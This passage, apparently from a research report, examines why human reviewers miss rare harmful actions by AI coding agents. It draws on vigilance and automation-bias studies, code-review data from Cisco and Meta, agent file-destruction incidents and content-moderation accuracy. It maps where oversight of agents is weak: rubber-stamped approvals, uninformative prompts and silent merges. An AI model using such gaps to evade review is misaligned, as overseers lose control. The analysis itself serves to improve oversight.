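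Trained radiologists and US airport security officers have also shown the effect in studies cited by *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so rarity is the most likely reason for the difference, although readers in a test session may also have tried harder. However, an earlier laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

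A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in the criterion of 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data, so the true shift may well be smaller, though probably still substantial.

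Some of these misses may just be hasty key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool in pictures of everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%. Before their corrections, they had missed 27% of the rare tools, so they must have noticed many of them just after answering "no".

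Haste doesn't explain every miss. When Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too fast, the miss rate stayed fairly high. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, so they may never see some of the targets they miss. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste explains misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

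Haste is a more plausible cause of mistakes when someone is clicking through an agent's prompts, and a correction key would be easy to add. If the harness waited a few seconds before running an approved command, a developer who noticed the mistake just after clicking could still withdraw the approval. But none of these experiments tested this on agents, and it wouldn't help a reviewer who never noticed the danger.

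Other remedies have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together, but only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right, but it also raised false alarms. More recently, experimenters scattered known targets through a search task and told people how they had done on them, which helped mostly with targets of the same kind. A team that plants only deletion commands may therefore make its reviewers better at catching deletions but little better at catching other harmful actions.

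Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This suggests giving reviewers of agents feedback on planted errors rather than on every harmless approval. Rewards can help too, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity influenced people more than reward when the two conflicted.

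### What an ideal reviewer would miss

A high miss rate for rare harm looks like negligence, but a reviewer who weighs the costs correctly would also miss a lot of it. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and missing a harmful action costs 100 times as much as stopping a harmless one. Let *p* be the base rate. The reviewer should reject an action when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. That gives this threshold:

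**k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]**

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the expression in square brackets is 999 × 1/100 = 9.99. Its natural logarithm is about 2.30, so k = 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15. The catch rate is then 1 − Φ(0.15), or about 44%, and the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(2.15), or about 1.6%. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Ideal threshold k | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
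|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | −0.20 | 99% | 58% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Only the criterion changes, because the same suspicious impression is much more likely to be a false alarm when harm is rare.

Suppose a manager tells the reviewer who sees 1 harmful action in 1,000 to be as strict as the one who sees 1 in 10. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful. The reviewer would catch nearly all of them instead of 4 or 5, but would also stop about 5,800 harmless actions instead of about 157. If one false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total loss would rise from about 717 to about 5,816. Under these assumptions, the more lenient standard is the better policy, even though it misses more than half of the harmful actions.

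That conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, the ideal reviewer would catch about 98% of the harmful actions and stop about 56% of the harmless ones when 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful. The two errors may also affect the reviewer and the organisation differently. Every false alarm delays the developer who is reviewing, whereas a leaked customer database mostly hurts other people. A criterion that is sensible for the developer can therefore be far too lax for the company.

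In the table, reviewers also catch a larger share of harmful actions when harm is more common. But raising the base rate in the stream they review requires a selector that can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. To raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a selector screening 10,000 actions might send reviewers 8 of the 10 harmful ones and only 72 of the 9,990 harmless ones. That takes a d′ of about 3.3, so the selector would have to be considerably better than the reviewer at telling the two apart.

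With such a selector, the reviewer would stop about 7.9 of the 10 harmful actions, compared with 4.4 under full review, and would raise about 42 false alarms instead of 157. The improvement comes from the information the selector adds. It would be smaller if the selector relied on the same clues as the reviewer, because the harmless actions it passed to the reviewer would be the ones that also look dangerous to a person. Planted errors would also raise the apparent base rate and might make reviewers more willing to reject actions, but they wouldn't make reviewers better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

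### Warnings people stop noticing

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often someone has seen the same thing, so it can affect a reviewer who has just started a session.

Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to study how people respond to repeated security warnings over a five-day working week. Participants paid less attention as the warnings recurred, and their attention recovered only partly between days. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

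However, people often stop when a software warning tells them to. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and different designs, so habituation alone can't explain the gap.

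An approval prompt is a much weaker signal of danger than a malware warning. It appears because the agent is about to take an action, usually a harmless one, so approving it is nearly always right. A new colour or layout might get a reviewer to look again, but approval would still nearly always be right. Showing fewer prompts for harmless actions would increase the share that should be rejected, as long as harmful actions still trigger prompts.

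### Trust in the agent, and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it with a simulated flight task. The instruments showed both groups of participants the same information, but one group also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. On the few occasions when the computer failed to prompt them, that group responded correctly to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for the group without the computer.

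Selective review may also lead reviewers to miss harmful actions, because people who know that an automated checker will alert them to danger may stop looking at anything it allows.

Expertise offers some protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Training might therefore reduce the bias, but even long experience didn't remove it.

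One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues list this among measures for people who oversee agents, but note early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. It suits a radiologist, who can study the image first, better than someone approving commands, because each command is already the agent's suggestion. A reviewer could write down in advance what the agent ought to do next, but doing so a hundred times a day would rarely be practical.

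Trust may also make reviewers worse at catching harmful actions over months or years. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job, stepping in when something goes wrong, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them for it. Someone who only approves an agent's work may lose the skill to do that work, and may lose track of what the agent has already done and why. Either loss would lower the reviewer's sensitivity, because a command that deletes a folder looks dangerous only to someone who knows what the folder is for.

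Bainbridge made an argument about industrial control rooms and reported no experiment, but some evidence has appeared since. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared results before and after the change, differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the drop.

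The case that supervising AI agents makes people worse at catching harmful actions is still mostly conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", drawing on studies of other kinds of automation and on developers' accounts of feeling distant from code they have to review. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't measure whether reviewers catch fewer errors. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, and the agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and give no example of it happening.

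The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest are also proposals: enforced breaks, rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and regular practice without the agent. Mackworth's results support breaks, at least for fading attention. Practice is a sensible response to lost skill, though they cite no trial in which it improved the oversight of agents. Rotation could make lost context worse, because a reviewer who takes over halfway through a task knows less about it than the previous reviewer.

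### Prompts that don't show the effect

Finally, even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful action if the agent doesn't ask for approval or the prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, so nobody was reviewing its actions. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

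One of the uninformative prompts requested approval to run `python3 setup.py`. Like the command in *Shall We Approve?*, this is a routine installation command that doesn't show what its script does. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user has permission to change. Someone who chose that option to save time on a one-word correction would have approved all future `sed -i` edits.

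These reports show that uninformative prompts can have serious consequences, but not what share of all prompts are uninformative. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage the user couldn't fully recover from. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out only later.

In signal detection theory, a reviewer who sees only the command has a d′ of 0 for this kind of harm, because the harmful `setup.py` and the harmless one produce identical prompts. The reviewer will block both at the same rate, however strict they are. Rest, rotation and better incentives can't change that. Training can help only if it teaches reviewers to read the script, which takes time and is impossible when the program comes without readable source code.

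The better remedy is to show reviewers the effect of each command. YoloFS, a system from the file study, sits between the agent and the computer's files. It lets commands run but holds back their changes until the user accepts them, and it lists which files each command created, changed or deleted. It asks for permission before certain sensitive steps, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo those.

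Claude Code was tested with and without YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11. In the other three it mistook the changes for normal behaviour, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. Without YoloFS, Claude Code didn't prevent the damage in any of the projects, though in one it stopped to ask the user first. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

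A program answered the prompts in these tests, so nobody knows whether a person would have rejected the three remaining changes. In one of them, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion and thought it was part of the job, and a hurried reviewer might well think the same. The layer also covers only files, so it wouldn't show a reviewer what an email contains or what a command does to a remote database.

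## Setting the pace of review: evidence from code review

Code reviewers can see the whole change and usually have hours to study it, unlike people who approve an agent's commands one at a time. A programmer bundles edits into a pull request, which Meta calls a diff, and a colleague compares the old and new versions side by side. The colleague comments on particular lines, then approves the change or asks for another version. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the shared code.

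Many organisations require code review for every change. Meta (2022) wrote in an engineering article that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". The company gave the usual reasons: reviewers catch bugs, teach good practice and maintain code quality. Programmers were already inspecting each other's work in formal meetings in the 1970s, and later moved to online tools. Universal review therefore has a much longer record in software than in the supervision of AI agents, and the tools log who commented, how long each review took and which changes were later undone.

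However, most of the problems code reviewers find aren't dangerous. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 75% of the problems reviewers found made code harder to maintain but didn't stop it working. A reviewer who leaves many useful comments may still catch few of the faults that would delete data or expose a secret.

### Lines per hour

The best-known advice on review pace comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* gives Smart Bear's own summary.

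Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and Smart Bear set a maximum of 400. Reviewers also found fewer when they read quickly. The company advised going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and thought that anyone reading more than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code at all. There is less evidence for its advice to stop after about an hour, which it calculated from a limit of 400 lines and a speed of 400 lines an hour. It also cited other research in which concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes.

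The totals average 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few enormous changes could account for much of that average. Still, although Cisco reviewed everything, much of the code must have been in reviews that Smart Bear considered too large to work well.

These limits are twenty years old and rest on weak evidence. Nobody planted errors, so nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Large changes often include code that someone has only moved, which has fewer new defects to find, and people read simple code faster. Both would produce Smart Bear's pattern even if reviewers were equally careful with every change. The limits are reasonable starting points for a team without its own measurements, but they don't show how much a slower pace would raise the catch rate.

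In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, the author had added explanatory notes to the change beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked beyond them. The finding is more relevant now because a coding agent can produce notes for every change without anyone rechecking the code, so the notes may reassure reviewers without having helped anyone catch mistakes.

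### The last file in the list

An experiment with planted defects provides better evidence that attention runs out. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spread over five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Unknown to the participants, two of the files each contained a defect. One was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for one country. The researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first and which came last.

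| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for the missing `break` is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects.

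The whole change was about 250 lines, well within Smart Bear's maximum, so keeping changes small doesn't fully solve the problem. Most review tools list files alphabetically. Putting the riskiest file first would direct attention to it without exempting anything from review, and is one of the easiest improvements for an organisation that wants to keep full review.

In ordinary projects the effect of position looks much smaller. Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for their length and whether they were tests. To see whether later files also had more bugs, Rahman and colleagues took files that were changed again in the next pull request and checked whether the new change fixed a bug. It did for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Alphabetical order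 groups files by folder, so some of this gap may come from the kind of code that tends to be listed late.

In the same study, each additional file in a code change reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so going from 2 files to 12 reduces those odds by about 60%. Yet changes with around ten files, not the smallest ones, had the fewest later bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes can lack the context a reviewer needs. That explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to split work into fragments just to meet a size limit.

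Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than the others. Reviewers seem to have noticed which files were risky without finding everything wrong with them. The comments may have prevented other bugs, but this kind of data can't show whether they did.

### How a speed target produces rubber-stamping

Review logs contain signs of rubber-stamping, though they don't directly record whether someone examined a change before approving it. The clearest sign is an approval that came faster than anyone could have read the change. At 1,000 lines an hour, a 300-line change takes 18 minutes to read, so someone who approves it two minutes after opening it has either skimmed it or not read it. The absence of comments is a weaker sign, because good code may need none. Reverts, where someone later undoes a merged change, show whether hasty approval did any damage.

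A team can combine these signs by flagging fast approvals without comments, then checking whether colleagues revert those changes more often than slowly reviewed changes of similar size and risk. If the revert rate is no higher, the fast approvals may have gone to easy changes. Some reverts are precautionary and some bugs never lead to one, so this check can supplement planted errors but not replace them.

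Meta had to guard against rubber-stamping when it tried to speed up review. In early 2021 its median change waited only a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day longer. Engineers were less satisfied the longer their slowest reviews took, so the company made cutting the wait for that slowest quarter its main target. Reviewers could shorten the wait by approving changes without reading them. Meta therefore also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which it expected to fall if they began rubber-stamping.

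Meta then tested a program that sent chat reminders about neglected changes. The average wait fell by 7%, and the share of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12%. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* reports that the trial began with 15 volunteer teams and used Eyeball Time as a safeguard. Another feature, which offered reviewers the next change as soon as they finished one, raised daily review actions by 17%. Meta's article gives no Eyeball Time results for either feature, so the additional review actions could reflect more clicking without more reading.

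Eyeball Time is still better than no safeguard, but it can mislead when the amount of code under review changes. If a team reviews twice as many lines in the same total time, it is reading twice as fast, yet the metric stays the same. Dividing the time by the number of changed lines would fix that, but the result would still include time when a reviewer has a change open and isn't reading it.

Reviewers may speed up even when nobody sets a target. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members review AI-written work and also have to repair any errors they miss. The chance of missing an error falls as review time *r* increases, but by less with each extra hour:

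**p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)**

Here p₀ is the chance that an error gets through with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains no matter how long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. The average human time spent on a piece of work is the review time plus the chance of a missed error multiplied by the hours needed to repair it.

In an invented example, p₀ is 20%, p∞ is 2% and κ is 2 per hour. A one-hour review misses an error in 4.4% of cases and a 15-minute review in 12.9%. If a missed error takes 5 hours to repair, the short review saves time, with review and repair averaging 0.90 hours in total against 1.22 for the long review. If the repair takes 20 hours, the long review saves time, averaging 1.89 hours against 2.83. The right pace therefore depends on how long a missed error takes to repair, so no single number of lines per hour can suit every change.

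Bartolucci and Vivo also show that when a queue is long, a reviewer who wants to keep total delay down should check fewer items and spend less time on those that still look risky, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. This result is about an idealised reviewer and isn't an observation of real ones, but it means that an organisation can get shallow reviews from conscientious people by giving them too much to review. The model also understates the harm from errors, since it includes the team's repair hours but leaves out the losses of anyone else affected.

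### Three times as much code

AI agents have added to reviewers' workload. The essay *Agentic Code Review* argues that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and that this is no longer true when an agent writes a thousand lines in moments.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person had about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier, while each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. It attributes more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Reviewers who spent two hours a day on review would need more than six to keep up at the same reading speed. Instead, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, and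 some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Estimates of how much agent-written code is merged without outside review vary widely. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) finds that 79% of agents' pull requests in one dataset, and 49% in another, merged with no outside comment or review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 1,249 of the 11,048 closed pull requests, or 11%, had no human comment. That study covered only fairly popular projects and included rejected requests, which probably explains part of the gap.

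Pull requests that merged silently took a median of about half an hour to close. When people stepped in, the median was 16 hours in one dataset and 50 hours in the other. People may step in mainly on difficult changes, so review may not have caused all of the difference.

Researchers also disagree about whether oversight is getting better or worse. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review in public projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers became more lenient over time. The 400 people they studied had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025.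 The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

Both results can be true, because more changes could be getting a review even as the average review becomes shallower. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review took place, which affects coverage, while Yu and colleagues measured what people did during reviews, which affects the catch rate.

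It is less certain that the reviews became shallower. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that neither the calendar date nor the size of the changes explained the trend. Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval best explains it, because people who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code.

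The study also shows why waiting time is a poor measure of how carefully people read. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes spent longer in a queue. The wording of comments doesn't help much either, because most comments are short. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found a median length of 11 words, with about a quarter of comments at five words or fewer. The number of comments can also mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that steer an agent from other human review, and Agarwal and colleagues summarise its result as more steering than evaluating. A request to add another test, for instance, doesn't show that the reviewer checked the existing code.

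### Reading the plan instead of the code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers found four common shortcuts that developers take when they can't read everything.

Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others relied on passing tests, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Many skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When the work involved an unfamiliar library or language, some simply trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

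That last case would count as full review in any log, but the reviewer didn't know enough to tell good code from bad. Relying on tests is risky for a different reason. Programmers in the silent-defect experiment missed most of the defects that passed the automatic checks. Reviewing a plan can catch a bad approach before the agent writes anything, but it can't show whether the agent followed the plan. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but that confidence is justified only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

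One participant still read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Seventeen interviews, mostly with heavy users at well-funded companies, can't establish how common these practices are, but they show that developers already review selectively, each choosing what to read without anyone measuring what they miss.

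### Reviewers that read everything, and changes that nobody reads

OpenAI has kept universal review by having an AI model read the code first. In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that the model reviews every pull request in the company's internal projects, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. A model doesn't tire, but its designers have to choose how much it reports. Listing every possible problem catches more real ones but makes them harder to find among the false alarms. Developers trust the model more when it reports only high-confidence problems, though it then misses more.

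Positive reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many problems the model catches, because nobody can react to a comment the model failed to make. Trębacz acknowledged that developers had begun to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe, and that the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same problems both times. People can also wrongly dismiss the model's comments. Trębacz described dismissing one and discovering, after an hour of investigation, that the model was right.

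Meta has gone further and dropped human review for some changes, four years after declaring that there were no exceptions. Its system, RADAR, first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. By default, RADAR considers only the lowest-risk 5% of human-written changes and the lowest-risk 50% of some well-tested kinds of automated change. Next, a language model reads the change and must report at least 8 out of 10 confidence that everything in it belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. AI-written changes that pass every step merge after a delay, during which a person can object. Changes that fail go to a human reviewer.

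By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and deemed none to have been "detected by a human reviewer", presumably meaning that a person would have missed them too. If so, human review would have added little here, although such judgements are hard to make in hindsight.

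Some of the paper's other claims need caution. It reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The paper also reports no loss of safety when Meta loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but it gives only overall incident and revert rates, not separate rates from before and after the threshold moved.

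Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Reviewers who checked only the flagged changes would need a catch rate about 1.7 times as high as under full review to stop as many of the incident-causing changes. If the flagged changes were of average size, reviewers could spend ten times as long on each. Fregnan's experiment and the Cisco data make some improvement plausible, but neither shows that extra time would raise the catch rate that much. Adams and colleagues leave measuring the defects that escape review to future work, so it isn't yet known whether Meta's reviewers catch more in the changes they still see.

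### What code review does besides catching defects

Judging code review by the defects it catches leaves out some of its main benefits. Programmers learn how a system works by reading each other's changes, and they may take more care when they know a colleague will look. A team that dropped review because it caught few bugs could find a year later that only one person understood the payment system.

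Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and online discussions about code review and built a theory of its effects from a sample of 3,100. In their account, careful review gives a team a shared understanding of its code. Shallow reviews build up "comprehension debt", meaning code that nobody on the team really understands, which makes later reviews worse. The theory organises practitioners' beliefs without testing them. Consistent with this theory, Rahman and colleagues cite older research linking the quality of software to how much of it people had reviewed.

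This is a good argument for having people read code attentively, but a weaker one for requiring them to approve everything. A reviewer who clicks approve without reading learns nothing, and authors who notice will stop expecting scrutiny. Many of the changes Meta exempts, such as removing unused code, would teach a reviewer little. Adams and colleagues analysed how knowledge spreads through review and judged the trade-off favourable so far, but warned that this could change as the system handles more. The argument is weaker still for approving an agent's individual commands, because a request to run the tests teaches a reviewer almost nothing about the code.

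AI also changes who learns from code review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones were examined only by the developer who wrote them. Those changes may be recorded as reviewed even though no second person has learned how the code works.

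## Speed, quotas and error in content moderation

Content moderators review posts, photos and videos for social media companies, usually much faster than code reviewers work. Each moderator takes the next item from a queue and decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) explains that items join the queue because a user reported them or an automated system flagged them. Human review is therefore selective overall, but moderators have to decide on everything in the queue, often while meeting a daily quota and keeping up an accuracy score.

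### Seconds per post

Most public figures on pace come from moderators' own accounts. The University of Queensland (2025) reported on interviews with moderators in India, and *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Gupta, Thomas and Chatterjee, 2025) gives the accuracy employers expected. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* summarises a report on workers in several countries. Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day* covers former moderators, some of whom have sued YouTube.

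| Moderators | Items per shift or day | Time per item | Accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 1,500 | 15–20 seconds | at least 95% |
| Colombia and Kenya | 700–1,000 | 7–12 seconds | not given |
| YouTube, former staff | 100–300 | not given | 95–98% |

An eight-hour shift without breaks leaves 19 seconds for each of 1,500 items, so the figures in the first row are consistent. The figures in the second can't describe a full shift spent deciding cases, because even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. These accounts give a range of workloads but don't establish a typical one. According to Altiorem, when moderators fall short of their targets, employers withhold bonuses that can make up as much as 70% of their pay.

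### What the accuracy score measures

Companies usually score moderators by having someone else review a sample of their decisions and counting how often the two agree. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes regular audits of random samples of decisions made by both the company's reviewers and its software.

Agreement is not the same as being right. Suppose a moderator makes the right yes-or-no decision in a share *m* of cases, the auditor does so in a share *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

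**agreement = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)**

If a moderator and an auditor are each right on 90% of posts, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of posts, including 1% where both are wrong. A perfect moderator would agree with this auditor on only 90% of posts. If a moderator agrees with the auditor on 95% of posts, they must be making the same mistake on at least 5%.

Reviewers with the same training and guidelines are likely to make the same mistakes, and an agreement score would count those mistakes as correct decisions. In a 2022 case before the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, two human reviewers had each wrongly removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting. Meta couldn't explain why, partly because moderators didn't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation.

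A moderator can score well on accuracy by leaving every post up. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 notices from EU users about allegedly illegal content, and about 19% of them led it to remove or restrict something. A moderator who left everything up would have agreed with the outcome about 81% of the time. In a queue where only 5% of posts break the rules, the same moderator would meet a 95% accuracy target without catching any violations.

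Some posts may have no settled answer against which to score a reviewer's decision. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets. They found only moderate agreement at the boundary between hate speech and other content. When Meta measures accuracy, it sometimes has two people label an item and a third break ties, according to its *Precision* (2025). This helps with careless mistakes but not with a misreading that most reviewers share.

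### Appeals and error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish the results. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed since the law took effect, according to the European Commission. The 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because users choose which ones to appeal.

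Facebook's figures show how wide the uncertainty is. It removed 23.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Users filed 2,253,559 complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or 35% of the number of complaints but only 3.3% of the number of removals. If every removal that nobody challenged was right, the error rate was about 3.3%. If unchallenged removals were wrong as often as challenged ones, it was about 35%. (Some complaints concerned earlier removals, so both figures are approximate.)

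Meta's own sampling gives an estimate between the two. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals across Facebook and Instagram worldwide was a mistake. By mid-2026, around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures combine decisions by people and software, so they don't show how accurate human moderators are. They also leave out harmful posts that stayed up.

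Complaints about posts left up succeeded less often. Facebook received 1,942,363 in the same six months and then removed 190,252 items, about 10%. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, disagreed with platforms much more often. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it examined 2,907 disputed decisions in the year to March 2026 and overturned 59% of them, including 63% of decisions to leave content up. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most. The centre also ruled for users in 7,378 cases where the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting those would raise the overturn rate to 88%, although nobody had judged whether the original decisions in those cases were right.

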